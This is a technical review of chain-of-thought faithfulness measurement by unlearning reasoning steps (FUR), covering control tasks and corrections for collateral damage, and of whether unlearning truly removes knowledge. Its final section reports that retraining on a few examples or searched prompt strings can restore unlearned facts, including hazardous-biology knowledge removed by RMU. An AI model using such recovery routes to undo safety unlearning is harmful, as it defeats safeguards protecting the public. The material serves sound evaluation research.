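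The learning-rate runs allow a rough comparison at similar efficacy. Each cell gives efficacy, then FF-hard, on 30 ARC-Challenge questions.

| Model | Milder unlearning | Stronger unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 35.2 / 46.7 | 66.0 / 60.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.3 / 76.7 | 69.3 / 96.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.6 / 30.0 | 74.1 / 73.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.4 / 53.3 | 69.2 / 76.7 |

Llama-3.2-3B has the highest score at both strengths of unlearning. Mistral-7B has the lowest score under milder unlearning but scores higher than Llama-3-8B under stronger unlearning. With 30 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the order of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B is uncertain at either strength.

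Part of its lead may come from its longer chains. On StrategyQA it wrote about 8.5 steps per question, while Llama-3-8B wrote 3.9. If unlearning any one step had a 10% chance of changing the answer, independently of the others, FF-hard would be about 34% for a chain of 3.9 steps and 59% for one of 8.5, even though the two models would be equally sensitive to each step. Real steps are not independent, so the true effect of length may be smaller.

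Comparisons become even less certain when researchers apply FUR to new models. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that average FF-hard fell from 67.6% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama to 36.3% for the 8-billion one and 22.8% for the 70-billion one. They used the 8-billion model's learning rates for the largest model instead of tuning new ones. Some of the last drop could reflect weaker unlearning, since the small models responded so differently to the same rate. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* also uses FUR's default hyperparameters for the loss. Using these settings does not reproduce the original strength of unlearning, because the original experiments varied only the learning rate by model and dataset.

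### What the efficacy figure means

An efficacy of 43%, the figure for Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, sounds like the loss of nearly half of something. How much it really is depends on how the calculation handles the length of the sentence. In the printed formula the factor $1/T$ cancels, which leaves only a product over the step's $T$ tokens:

$$E = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{T}\frac{p_{\text{after}}(r_j)}{p_{\text{before}}(r_j)}$$

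For a step of 20 tokens, an efficacy of 43% then means that each token kept about $0.57^{1/20}$, or 97%, of its probability. If only the eight tokens in content words became less likely, each would lose about 7%. In the sentence about Eminem, "rapper" might fall in probability from 0.60 to 0.56, and the model would still usually write it.

Length-normalized probability more often means a per-token average, such as the geometric mean:

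$$\bar{p}(r) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{T} p(r_j)\right)^{1/T}$$

A 43% fall in this average is far more drastic. The typical token's probability falls to 57% of its original value, so "rapper" would go from 0.60 to about 0.34, and the probability of the whole 20-token sentence would fall to roughly 1/80,000 of its original value.

The published descriptions don't make clear which calculation produced the figures, so only the code behind the experiments can settle the question. Tutek and colleagues call the quantity length-normalized but give a formula that divides the product by $T$, and Mitsuhashi and colleagues repeat that formula. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* also defines efficacy through a "length-normalized probability" without specifying the normalization.

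At the highest learning rates, three of the four models reached an efficacy of 80% or 81% and went no higher, even where they had changed a large share of their answers to unrelated questions. Under the printed formula, a 20-token sentence that keeps a fifth of its probability has lost only 8% per token, which seems very little for models so badly disturbed. Efficacy may have stopped near 80% because it was averaged over the five iterations, with almost no erasure in the first and nearly total erasure in the other four. This is a guess, because Tutek and colleagues describe that kind of averaging for specificity but not for efficacy. If it is correct, the final model has lost more than the efficacy figures indicate.

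The choice of formula affects what a changed answer means. If the typical word lost 3% of its probability, answers are changing after the text has been weakened very slightly, not erased. The printed formula also makes long sentences look more thoroughly unlearned than short ones. A loss of 3% per token gives an efficacy of 26% for a 10-token sentence and 60% for a 30-token sentence.

Whichever formula applies, efficacy is measured on only one wording of a step, the original sentence after its original prefix. That prefix may already contain many of the step's words. In an example from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, the question is about the best example of an object that refracts light, and the third step is "Eyeglasses (A) are a great example of an object that refracts light." Nearly every content word in that sentence appears in the question and its options. A drop in the sentence's probability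 may therefore show mainly that the model is less likely to repeat the question, and its knowledge of refraction might be unchanged.

After unlearning, the model may also express the same fact in other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, used NPO, the loss that FUR uses, to make a 1-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn facts about invented authors. One target answer was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. Unlearning cut the probability measure from 0.98 to 0.06, a relative drop of about 94%. The altered model still replied "She mainly writes in English" when asked which language she writes in.

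Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one raises that of others. The gains tend to go to continuations that were already likely, which are often paraphrases of the original. In FUR, lowering the probability of "rapper" after "Eminem is a skilled" could raise that of "lyricist" or "hip-hop artist". FUR trains on one sentence for five updates, a much smaller intervention than theirs, so the size of the effect in FUR is unknown.

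A broken model can score well on such a measure too. When Li and colleagues used plain gradient ascent, the model answered a question about an author's parents by repeating the word "always", and the probability of the target answer fell to zero. A model with high efficacy may therefore have lost the fact, reworded it, or lost the ability to write coherently. FUR's specificity and MMLU checks would detect the incoherence, but they cannot distinguish a lost fact from a reworded one.

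*Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics* (2025) proposes replacing measures tied to one reference response with a comparison between the unlearned model's whole output distribution and that of a model trained only on the data to be kept. This works when researchers have added the facts themselves, as with invented authors. For FUR, it would mean retraining Llama-3-8B without anything that taught it that Eminem is a rapper, which is impractical. Measuring the probability of several paraphrases of each step would be an easier improvement.

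### Two explanations for the correlation

Efficacy and FF-hard rise together across the learning-rate runs. Tutek and colleagues reported a correlation of about 0.93 on four datasets, and 0.889 after adding TruthfulQA. Each data point is one combination of model, dataset and learning rate, averaged over 30 questions.

They take the correlation as evidence that unlearning reaches information the model uses for its answer, because otherwise the answer would stay the same. On this view, a low score under weak unlearning means the information was not fully erased, and more precise methods would reveal more faithful reasoning. In the version with four datasets, they also took the correlation as a sign that the models' chains of thought are "generally faithful".

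But a higher learning rate would raise both efficacy and FF-hard even if the answer had never depended on the sentence, because larger updates lower the probability of the sentence and also disturb whatever else the model uses to pick a letter. In the six StrategyQA runs for Llama-3-8B, FF-hard has a correlation of 0.99 with efficacy and 0.95 with the loss of specificity. Six runs are too few to tell from these correlations which explanation is better.

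At the rates Tutek and colleagues finally chose, the correlation between efficacy and FF-hard falls to only about 0.08 across the four models and the four datasets other than TruthfulQA. Very weak erasure tends to go with low scores, but otherwise efficacy does little to predict how a model's score compares with other models' scores. The strong correlation comes mostly from varying the strength of unlearning.

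Specificity gives a rough idea of how much general disturbance could contribute to FF-hard. At $1\times10^{-5}$ on StrategyQA, each altered Llama-3-8B changed its answer to an unrelated question 5.2% of the time. If the steps were independent, with 3.9 steps per chain, the answer to an unrelated question would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once. The observed FF-hard was 33.3%. At $3\times10^{-5}$, the same calculation gives 60%, against an observed 86.7%. Assuming independence probably raises these estimates, because the same questions tend to be affected every time, while ignoring the extra chances from the five iterations lowers them.

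The ARC-Challenge results fit Tutek and colleagues' explanation better. Raising Llama-3-8B's learning rate from $3\times10^{-6}$ to $1\times10^{-5}$ increased efficacy from 3.3% to 35.2% and FF-hard from 13.3% to 46.7%, while specificity fell only from 99.1% to 97.6%. The same calculation predicts an FF-hard of about 10% at the higher rate, well below the observed 46.7%. General disturbance alone does not seem to explain that gap, though shared vocabulary could.

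Repeating the test with irrelevant text at every learning rate would help separate the two explanations. At each rate, researchers would unlearn the real step in one copy of the model and an unrelated sentence of similar length in another, then ask both copies the same question. If general disturbance drives the score, answers should change about equally often in both conditions. If the answer depends on the step, unlearning the real step should change many more answers at moderate rates. The gap would disappear at a rate of zero, where no answers change, and at a very high rate, where nearly all do. The rate with the widest gap would also be a more principled choice than a cutoff at 95% specificity.

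Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Mitsuhashi and colleagues came closest. They unlearned irrelevant sentences, though only at FUR's chosen rates, and this changed 22.1% of Llama-3-8B's answers. They report that it lowered the probability of the real step only 11% as much as unlearning the step itself did, which is an efficacy of roughly 4%. When Tutek and colleagues unlearned real steps at a rate low enough to give Llama-3-8B a similar efficacy, an average of 10% of answers changed on the same four datasets. The comparison is loose because the samples differ and the 10% figure rests on 120 questions. Still, the irrelevant text changed about twice as many answers for a similar drop in the real step's probability, which suggests that the size of the update itself matters.

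## Answers that change because of collateral damage

Mitsuhashi and colleagues, in a student research workshop paper from July 2026, repeated the FUR experiment with two control tasks that apply the same unlearning procedure to text that should not matter. Llama-3-8B changed 22.1% of its answers after unlearning irrelevant sentences, and FUR would have counted the chain as faithful in each of those cases. Elazar and colleagues used the same logic in their work on BERT, deleting random directions to show how much damage any deletion does.

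In the irrelevant-step control, the model unlearns a sentence unrelated to the question, such as one about eyeglasses refracting light for the Eminem question. In the word-shuffle control, it unlearns the real step with the words scrambled, which keeps the vocabulary but removes most of what the sentence asserted. If FF-hard measures whether the model uses its stated reasoning, both controls should change very few answers.

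Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the answer changed after unlearning the real steps, then irrelevant sentences, then shuffled steps.

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 68.2 / 36.4 / 56.6 | 40.6 / 22.3 / 27.4 | 14.2 / 13.8 / 12.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 69.6 / 41.7 / 51.8 | 43.1 / 23.9 / 28.9 | 25.0 / 17.8 / 16.0 |
| Sports | 63.1 / 62.5 / 50.0 | 26.9 / 17.0 / 19.3 | 26.8 / 22.2 / 23.2 |
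| StrategyQA | 69.4 / 41.6 / 45.7 | 34.4 / 25.3 / 23.1 | 25.0 / 29.7 / 29.7 |
| Average | 67.6 / 45.6 / 51.0 | 36.3 / 22.1 / 24.7 | 22.8 / 20.9 / 20.4 |

For Llama-3-8B, unlearning the real steps changed more answers than either control on all four datasets, so a step's content or wording matters. But unlearning irrelevant sentences alone produced about three fifths of the original score.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, the real steps and the controls changed almost the same share of answers. On StrategyQA, both controls changed more answers (29.7%) than the real steps did (25.0%), but that difference could be chance. With about 200 questions per dataset, the gap on a single dataset has a margin of error of roughly nine points, and the average gap over four datasets has a margin of about four. The 70-billion model's average gap of 1.9 points is within that margin, so it can't be distinguished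 from zero, while the 8-billion model's average gap of 14.2 points is outside it.

Llama-3.2-3B's result on Sports supports the suspicion that the model was guessing. Its direct answers there are right only half the time, and unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 62.5% of them, almost as many as unlearning the real steps did (63.1%). Oddly, unlearning shuffled steps changed only 50.0%, although they are closer to the question than irrelevant sentences.

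On ARC-Challenge, the same model changed 36.4% of its answers after unlearning irrelevant sentences and 56.6% after unlearning shuffled steps. So most of the gap between irrelevant sentences and real steps appears when the unlearned text shares the question's words. The effect is smaller in Llama-3-8B, which changed 22.3% of its answers after unlearning irrelevant sentences, 27.4% after shuffled steps and 40.6% after real ones.

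Unlearning the control texts also changed the reasoning that the models wrote. Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared each model's chains of thought from before and after unlearning using ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording two texts share, with 1 meaning identical wording. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap in single words was 0.45 after unlearning real steps, 0.56 after irrelevant sentences and 0.53 after shuffled steps. They conclude that unlearning "strongly influences the decoding capability of the models". The scores can't show this on their own, because one changed word early in a chain can change everything after it, and a good paraphrase also scores low. Still, unlearning an irrelevant sentence also changes the reasoning, so new reasoning after unlearning a real step is weaker evidence than it seemed that the model had used that step.

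### Why high specificity does not prevent this

Specificity in the control runs was mostly above 95%, the level Tutek and colleagues require. FF-hard can still be badly inflated, because specificity measures the effect of unlearning a single sentence, and small error rates add up across a chain's sentences.

Let $S$ be the specificity and $k$ the number of steps in a chain. If each altered model has a chance of $1-S$ of changing the answer by accident, and these accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

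$$A = 1 - S^k$$

For Llama-3-8B on ARC-Challenge, specificity is 98.3% and the average chain has 4.36 steps, so the formula gives about 7%. On StrategyQA, specificity is 95.7% and the average chain has 3.90 steps, so it gives about 16%, roughly half of the 30.7% that Tutek and colleagues report as FF-hard. An earlier version of their paper lists 8.5 steps per StrategyQA question, but that figure doesn't separate the models, and Llama-3-8B's chains are less than half as long. Using 8.5 steps would raise the result to 31%, which would seem to account for the whole score.

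The next table compares this estimate with what Mitsuhashi and colleagues measured. The step counts and specificity come from the original FUR experiments.

| Dataset and model | Steps | Specificity (%) | Estimated changes (%) | Changes with irrelevant text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 4.36 | 98.3 | 7.2 | 22.3 |
| OpenBookQA, 8B | 4.24 | 97.7 | 9.4 | 23.9 |
| Sports, 8B | 3.96 | 98.1 | 7.3 | 17.0 |
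| StrategyQA, 8B | 3.90 | 95.7 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 7.25 | 98.1 | 13.0 | 36.4 |
| OpenBookQA, 3B | 6.71 | 96.1 | 23.4 | 41.7 |
| Sports, 3B | 7.29 | 96.6 | 22.3 | 62.5 |
| StrategyQA, 3B | 8.45 | 96.9 | 23.4 | 41.6 |

The irrelevant sentences changed 1.6 to 3.1 times as many answers as estimated. This is surprising because accidental changes tend to cluster on the same few questions, which should make the estimate too high.

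The results for real steps show how strong this clustering is. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning a single step changed Llama-3-8B's answer 19.8% of the time. If the steps' effects were independent, at least one step would change the answer on 62% of questions, but the observed figure was 39.6%. For Phi-3-mini on StrategyQA, the same calculation gives 52%, against an observed 22.2%. Across all four models and the four datasets with step-level figures, assuming independence overstates the share of questions where the answer changes by a factor of 1.3 to 2.3.

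Dependence between steps cannot explain why the controls changed more answers than estimated. If 4.36 sentences each change 1.7% of answers, together they can change at most 7.4%, even if no two change the same answer. The control on ARC-Challenge changed 22.3%, so each control sentence must have changed at least 5% of the tested answers on average.

The five training iterations probably explain a good part of the difference, since FF-hard counts a change after any one of them. With an average error of 1.7% per iteration, up to 37% of answers could change at some point during the unlearning of 4.36 sentences. The true figure should be much lower, because a model that changes its answer in the third iteration will often give the same new answer in the fourth.

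The specificity average also covers hundreds of altered models but only 20 questions per dataset. Suppose one test question in ten has an answer that changes easily. A random sample of 20 would contain none of these fragile questions about 12% of the time, and at most one about 39% of the time. Specificity would then look excellent despite the fragile questions in the wider test set.

### Damage close to the unlearned text

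The 20 questions are also poorly suited to detecting some kinds of damage, because they are usually unrelated to the unlearned sentence. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured how far pieces of retained text lay from the forget set in a model's internal representations, then compared the model's outputs before and after unlearning. Outputs changed more for text that was closer to the forget set. Dolgova and Stich had predicted this kind of pattern in earlier theoretical work.

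The sentence that FUR unlearns is closer to the question it was written to answer than to most other texts, so unlearning it might disturb the model's answer to that question but not its answers to the 20 others. The irrelevant-step control would also miss this damage, because its sentences are far from the question. The word-shuffle control should catch part of it.

FUR's retain set offers little protection here because its four sentences come from randomly chosen questions. *What Should LLMs Forget* proposes sampling nearby retained text more often during training. For the Eminem step, that could mean retaining other facts about him and about mathematics competitions. But it is hard to decide how closely related the retained text should be, since a sentence about his albums might preserve the fact that the test is meant to erase. *PreUnlearn* (2026) instead audits pairs of forget sets and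 evaluation sets before any unlearning, to estimate where damage will occur. Such an audit could flag FUR questions whose answers are likely to change because of collateral damage.

### Stable accuracy and changed answers

Tutek and colleagues also found that MMLU accuracy hardly changed after unlearning. That rules out a general collapse, but accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. If 4% of answers go from right to wrong and another 4% go from wrong to right, the score is unchanged even though at least 8% of the answers are different.

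Answers can also change when engineers compress a model, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared compressed models with the originals and found that some answers flipped from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, while accuracy stayed similar. Besides accuracy, they recommend reporting the percentage of flipped answers and the KL divergence between the two models' outputs. Compression is a useful comparison because it does not target any particular fact, so the flips cannot mean that the model has lost a step of its reasoning.

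Such flips may occur because the margin is narrow, meaning the chosen option was only slightly more probable than the runner-up. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) examines how the number of flips relates to the size of a disturbance by disturbing a fixed model in a controlled way. The same approach would suit FUR. If researchers sorted questions by the margin of the original direct answer, accidental changes should be concentrated where the margin is narrow. Changes on questions with wide margins would be better evidence that the step mattered, though even a wide margin can disappear if unlearning damages something the model needs to answer the question.

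A changed answer letter also gives little information about what happened to the model. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) describes a question from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, on which two unlearning methods changed a model's choice from the correct B to D. One of the methods was NPO, which FUR uses. Although both unlearned models chose D, they behaved quite differently. This is only one example, but it shows why a multiple-choice test cannot distinguish a lost fact from a damaged ability to answer.

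### Chain length and model size

Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that FF-hard varies a lot with model size and with the number of steps in the chain, and that the controls help explain both. The step counts make it possible to separate the effect of chain length from the model's fragility per sentence. If the control sentences act independently, Llama-3-8B's control score of 22.3% over 4.36 steps on ARC-Challenge implies that each sentence changed its answer about 5.6% of the time. For Llama-3.2-3B, 36.4% over 7.25 steps implies about 6.1%. The rates are also close on OpenBookQA (6.2% for the larger model and 7.7% for the smaller) and on StrategyQA (7.2% and 6.2%). On these three datasets, the smaller model was hardly more fragile per sentence, and its higher control scores come mostly from its longer chains. Sports is the exception, with 4.6% for the larger model and 12.6% for the smaller,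 which was answering at chance.

The control, however, accounts for little of the drop from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter model. FF-hard fell by 13.5 points, while the irrelevant-step score fell by only 1.2. Taken at face value, this result means that the largest model's answers did not depend on its written reasoning in any way that FUR could detect.

### Subtracting the control

A simple correction is to subtract the control score from FF-hard. With irrelevant sentences as the control, Mitsuhashi and colleagues report average differences of 22.0 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 14.2 for the 8-billion and 1.9 for the 70-billion.

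Plain subtraction understates the step's effect when the control score is high. Out of 100 questions, collateral damage would change Llama-3.2-3B's answer on about 46, regardless of what the model had used. A real effect of the step can show up only on the other 54, so the additional 22 changes are about 40% of the questions where an effect could appear.

To put this generally, let $c$ be the share of questions on which damage alone would change the answer, and $u$ the share on which losing the step's content would change it. If the two are independent, an answer survives only when neither changes it:

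$$1 - \text{FF} = (1-c)(1-u), \qquad u = \frac{\text{FF} - c}{1 - c}$$

The table applies both corrections to the averages. Each pair of percentages gives the result with irrelevant sentences as the control, then with shuffled steps.

| Model | FF-hard | Plain subtraction | Corrected rate $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.6 | 22.0 / 16.6 | 40 / 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.3 | 14.2 / 11.6 | 18 / 15 |
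| Llama-3-70B | 22.8 | 1.9 / 2.3 | 2 / 3 |

The choice between plain subtraction and the corrected rate matters most for the smallest model, whose result nearly doubles under the corrected rate. It also affects how much of the difference between models the control explains. FF-hard is 31 points higher for the 3-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one. Plain subtraction reduces that gap to 8 points, the corrected rate only to 22. Averages also obscure differences between datasets. With irrelevant sentences as the control, the corrected rate for Llama-3.2-3B is only 2% on Sports but between 48% and 50% on each of the other three datasets.

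Neither correction is exact. The formula assumes independence, which probably fails because answers with narrow margins are easier to change both by accident and by removing something the model used. If these two groups of questions overlap more than chance would predict, the step mattered on more questions than the formula gives. Subtraction assumes no overlap, so it gives the lowest value consistent with the data. With complete overlap, the true figure for Llama-3-8B could be as high as the original 36.3%.

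All of this assumes that unlearning a real step does as much collateral damage as unlearning the control text. If damage is greatest near the unlearned text, as *What Should LLMs Forget* found, then unlearning a real step does more damage to its own question than unlearning an irrelevant sentence does, and the true figure could be even lower than plain subtraction gives. The shuffled control narrows this gap, but unlearning it may also erase some of the step's meaning.

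### Objections to the controls

The comparison for the 70-billion-parameter model is the weakest, because Mitsuhashi and colleagues reused the learning rates from the 8-billion-parameter model. But those rates were high enough that unlearning irrelevant sentences changed 20.9% of the larger model's answers, almost as many as the 22.1% for the smaller model.

The written reasoning is further evidence that unlearning affected the large model. Averaged over the three ROUGE scores, the overlap between its new and original chains was 0.37 after unlearning real steps and 0.50 after unlearning irrelevant sentences. For Llama-3-8B, the overlap was 0.35 and 0.48, so unlearning a real step had about the same extra effect on the wording in both models. In the larger model, it had barely any extra effect on the answer. That model may have had other ways to reach the same answer, or a better-tuned learning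 rate might still reveal a gap between real steps and irrelevant sentences.

The control sentences may also be poorly matched to the real steps. They can differ in length, in the number of content words and in how strongly the model expects those words. Expectation matters because training lowers a word's probability $\pi$ by pushing down the raw score from which the model computes it, and the strength of the push is proportional to $1-\pi$. If the model gives "rapper" a probability of 0.6 in the original sentence, this factor is 0.4. If the probability is only 0.01 in the shuffled sentence, the factor is 0.99, about two and a half times as large. Shuffled text could therefore cause bigger updates and more damage than the real step. Training algorithms that rescale their updates, such as the widely used Adam, would remove much of this difference.

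Shuffling also has the opposite problem. The words "Eminem", "rapper", "skilled" and "math" suggest most of the original point in any order. FUR targets only content words, so the real and shuffled versions train on the same words and differ only in the context. Some answers that changed under the shuffled control may have changed because the model lost a fact it was using. Subtracting that control would then remove real detections along with the accidental changes.

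Unlearning the irrelevant sentences also slightly weakened the real step, so a defender of FUR could make a similar argument about them. But this weakening seems too small to explain three fifths of the score.

The evidence covers three Llama models and four datasets. There are no control scores for Mistral-7B, Phi-3-mini or TruthfulQA, a dataset on which Tutek and colleagues obtained some of their highest results. Control scores range from 12.8% to 62.5% even within the Llama family, so they can't be applied to other models or datasets.

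### What remains of the lower bound

When Tutek and colleagues call FF-hard a lower bound on faithfulness, they more or less assume that $f$, the share of all chains that are unfaithful but counted as faithful, is zero. The controls show that $f$ is not close to zero. If damage affects faithful and unfaithful chains equally often, then $f = c(1-F)$, where $F$ is again the true share of faithful chains.

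The published FF-hard score of 36% for Llama-3-8B is not a lower bound on faithfulness, because a true rate of 18% is also compatible with the data. If 18% of the chains were faithful and FUR detected all of them, damage would change the answer on 22.1% of the remaining 82%. This would add another 18 points and bring FF-hard to the observed 36%.

If the control text does at least as much damage as the real steps, the difference between the two scores still gives a weaker lower bound on faithfulness, however much damage and use overlap. This bound is 12% to 14% for Llama-3-8B and 17% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B, depending on the control. For the 70-billion-parameter model it is 2%, too close to zero to establish anything. True faithfulness may be much higher in all three models, since FUR can still miss faithful chains for the reasons Tutek and colleagues give.

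Their claim that FUR identifies faithful explanations with high precision is less well supported. Under the independence assumption, losing the step's content would have been enough to change the answer on about half of the questions that FUR counts as faithful for Llama-3-8B (18 out of 36). The proportion is about 60% for Llama-3.2-3B and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter model. These are averages over many questions, so we can't tell from them in which individual chains losing the content would have been enough.

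To judge individual chains, researchers would need controls for each question. They could unlearn a real step and, separately, 20 irrelevant sentences matched to it in length and strength. If the real step were no different in kind from the others, the chance that it alone would change the answer would be at most 1 in 21, just under 5%. A chain with four steps has four chances to pass this test by accident, so it would need about 80 control sentences for the same level of confidence. Researchers would still need shuffled or closely related sentences as controls to rule out damage near the question.

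FUR already includes most of the work needed for such a test. For example, the copy of Llama-3-8B that has unlearned a sentence about eyeglasses can serve as an irrelevant-step control for the Eminem question. One run of FUR on one dataset produces about 900 altered copies of that model. Researchers would only have to put every question to every copy, instead of the same 20 questions they use now.

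## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only hidden

Control tasks can reveal that unlearning has changed too much. Unlearning can also change too little, because a model that is less likely to write that Eminem is a rapper after unlearning may still have the fact. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) proposes a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948, but suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the model had learned that year instead. Under this definition, unlearning has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the resulting weights which of the two years the model had originally learned.

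Write $Y$ for the correct answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, which excludes many reasoning steps. For example, a model that remembers Eminem's albums could deduce his profession from them, even after unlearning perfectly erased the sentence that states it.

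### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for billions of weights, so Deeb and Roger looked for surviving information by relearning. They collected facts that could not be guessed from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They unlearned a whole set of these facts, retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Since the retraining left out the test facts, a model that could then answer questions about them must have kept them in some form. Retraining can bring them back, possibly because unlearning trained the model to suppress facts of that kind in general, and retraining on some of them weakens the suppression for all.

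Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and tried three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, training on wrong answers, and RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which disturbs the model's activations on the forget set. They unlearned plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test. Their measure was

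$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, at settings that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. This rate slightly overstates recovery, because guessing among four options already gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, a model with none of the facts would have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the accuracy above chance had returned. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. With RMU on the historical dates, accuracy returned to a high level even at a strength that cut accuracy on retained material to 25%.

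The results were different for invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first trained the model on and then unlearned. The recovery rate was below 35%, not far from guessing, after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but it stayed high after RMU. Facts added in a short round of later training may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining. FUR deals with the second kind, since Llama-3-8B learned who Eminem is during pretraining.

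A fact may still be in the model even if retraining fails to recover it. Unlearning could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that training on some of them would not recover the rest. To test how well retraining works against such targeted hiding, Deeb and Roger trained invented birthdays into the lower half of the network's layers. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the upper half, so the facts must still have been in the model. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining quickly raised it to 83%.

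### When retraining teaches the answers

The argument from recovery fails if retraining supplies the knowledge that it seems to uncover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, showed that this can happen even when the facts look independent. They wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each of the 200 invented authors in TOFU, a widely used unlearning benchmark. They then trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions and tested it on questions about other invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have already learned anything about them. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still improved significantly, even though facts about one invented author give no information about another.

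In an unlearning study, the same improvement would have looked like recovered knowledge, but it can be explained without any hidden knowledge. Feng and colleagues attribute it to spurious correlations in the benchmark. For example, the correct options might share a style that the wrong ones lack. Phi-1.5 may also have become better at answering multiple-choice questions in general.

One safeguard is to retrain a model that never had the facts and measure how much its accuracy rises. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birthdays, and the best score was 31.2%, only slightly above guessing. They could not do it for facts from pretraining, because nobody has a copy of Llama-3-8B that lacks them. The 88% figure therefore depends partly on their judgement that learning some of the facts does not help a model guess the others. That judgement seems reasonable for historical dates, because knowing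 the year of one event rarely tells you the year of another.

Accidental teaching cannot explain every recovery. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which the unlearning method RMU reduced a model's score on a set of biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%. The test has more than a thousand questions, so five examples could not contain the answers.

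A prompt can carry information into a model too. Some researchers test unlearning by searching by computer for a string of text that makes the model answer correctly when placed before each question. Feng and colleagues estimated that a string of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding correct answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the string could contain the answers. The 1,500 bits is an upper limit, and a particular string may hold less. But in one test, a string found using a model that had memorized the questions raised an ordinary model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

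Feng and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions in two ways, by taking the most probable letter and by comparing the probabilities of the written-out answers. After retraining, unlearned models tended to regain their original accuracy when scored on letters but not when scored on text, and the shortfall was clearest for models unlearned with NPO. This matters for FUR, which uses NPO to train on the words of a sentence and then checks which letter the model picks. A model's access to a fact when it picks a letter can evidently differ from its access when it writes the fact out, so a fall in the sentence's probability is weak evidence about the knowledge the model uses to pick a letter.

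### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

How well knowledge returns also depends on how strong the unlearning was. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies forgetting by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if performance collapses on the retained material as well as on the forget set. It is reversible if brief retraining restores nearly all performance on the forget set. Unlearning methods aim for forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic, which Xu and colleagues did not observe in their main experiments.

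Unlearning a single batch of text had a mild and reversible effect on Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. NPO with a KL penalty, the combination FUR uses, lowered accuracy on the forget set by only a few points from 78.9%. Gradient ascent lowered it to between 58% and 65%, depending on the learning rate. After retraining on the forget set, accuracy was back between 75% and 79% for all the methods. With gradient ascent, the model's activations had hardly changed in any layer, even though its accuracy had dropped.

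Xu and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity of the output. A model computes a raw score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities, so a small change to the last layers can alter the result while everything earlier stays the same. If the scores for (B) and (A) on the Eminem question were 2.0 and 1.8, lowering the score for (B) by 0.3 would change the answer to (A), even if the model's knowledge of rappers and mathematics stayed the same.

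The results were different when they made Yi-6B unlearn 100 batches one after another. The table shows the percent accuracy for gradient ascent. Drift is the average distance that the model's activations on the forget set moved along the two directions in which the original activations varied most. It was measured before retraining.

| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, retrained | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, retrained | Drift |
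|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 65.2 | 9.6 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 | 11.5 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 133.2 |

The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. Judged by accuracy, the unlearned model looked broken at all three rates. Retraining repaired it completely at the first two rates but hardly at all at the third. The drift in the activations distinguished these cases before any retraining. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit has changed inside a model.

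Here the retraining used the forget set itself, so it could have taught the models the material again. Some models finished above their original accuracy, at up to 83.8%. These recoveries are weaker evidence of surviving knowledge than those found by Deeb and Roger, who kept the test facts out of the retraining.

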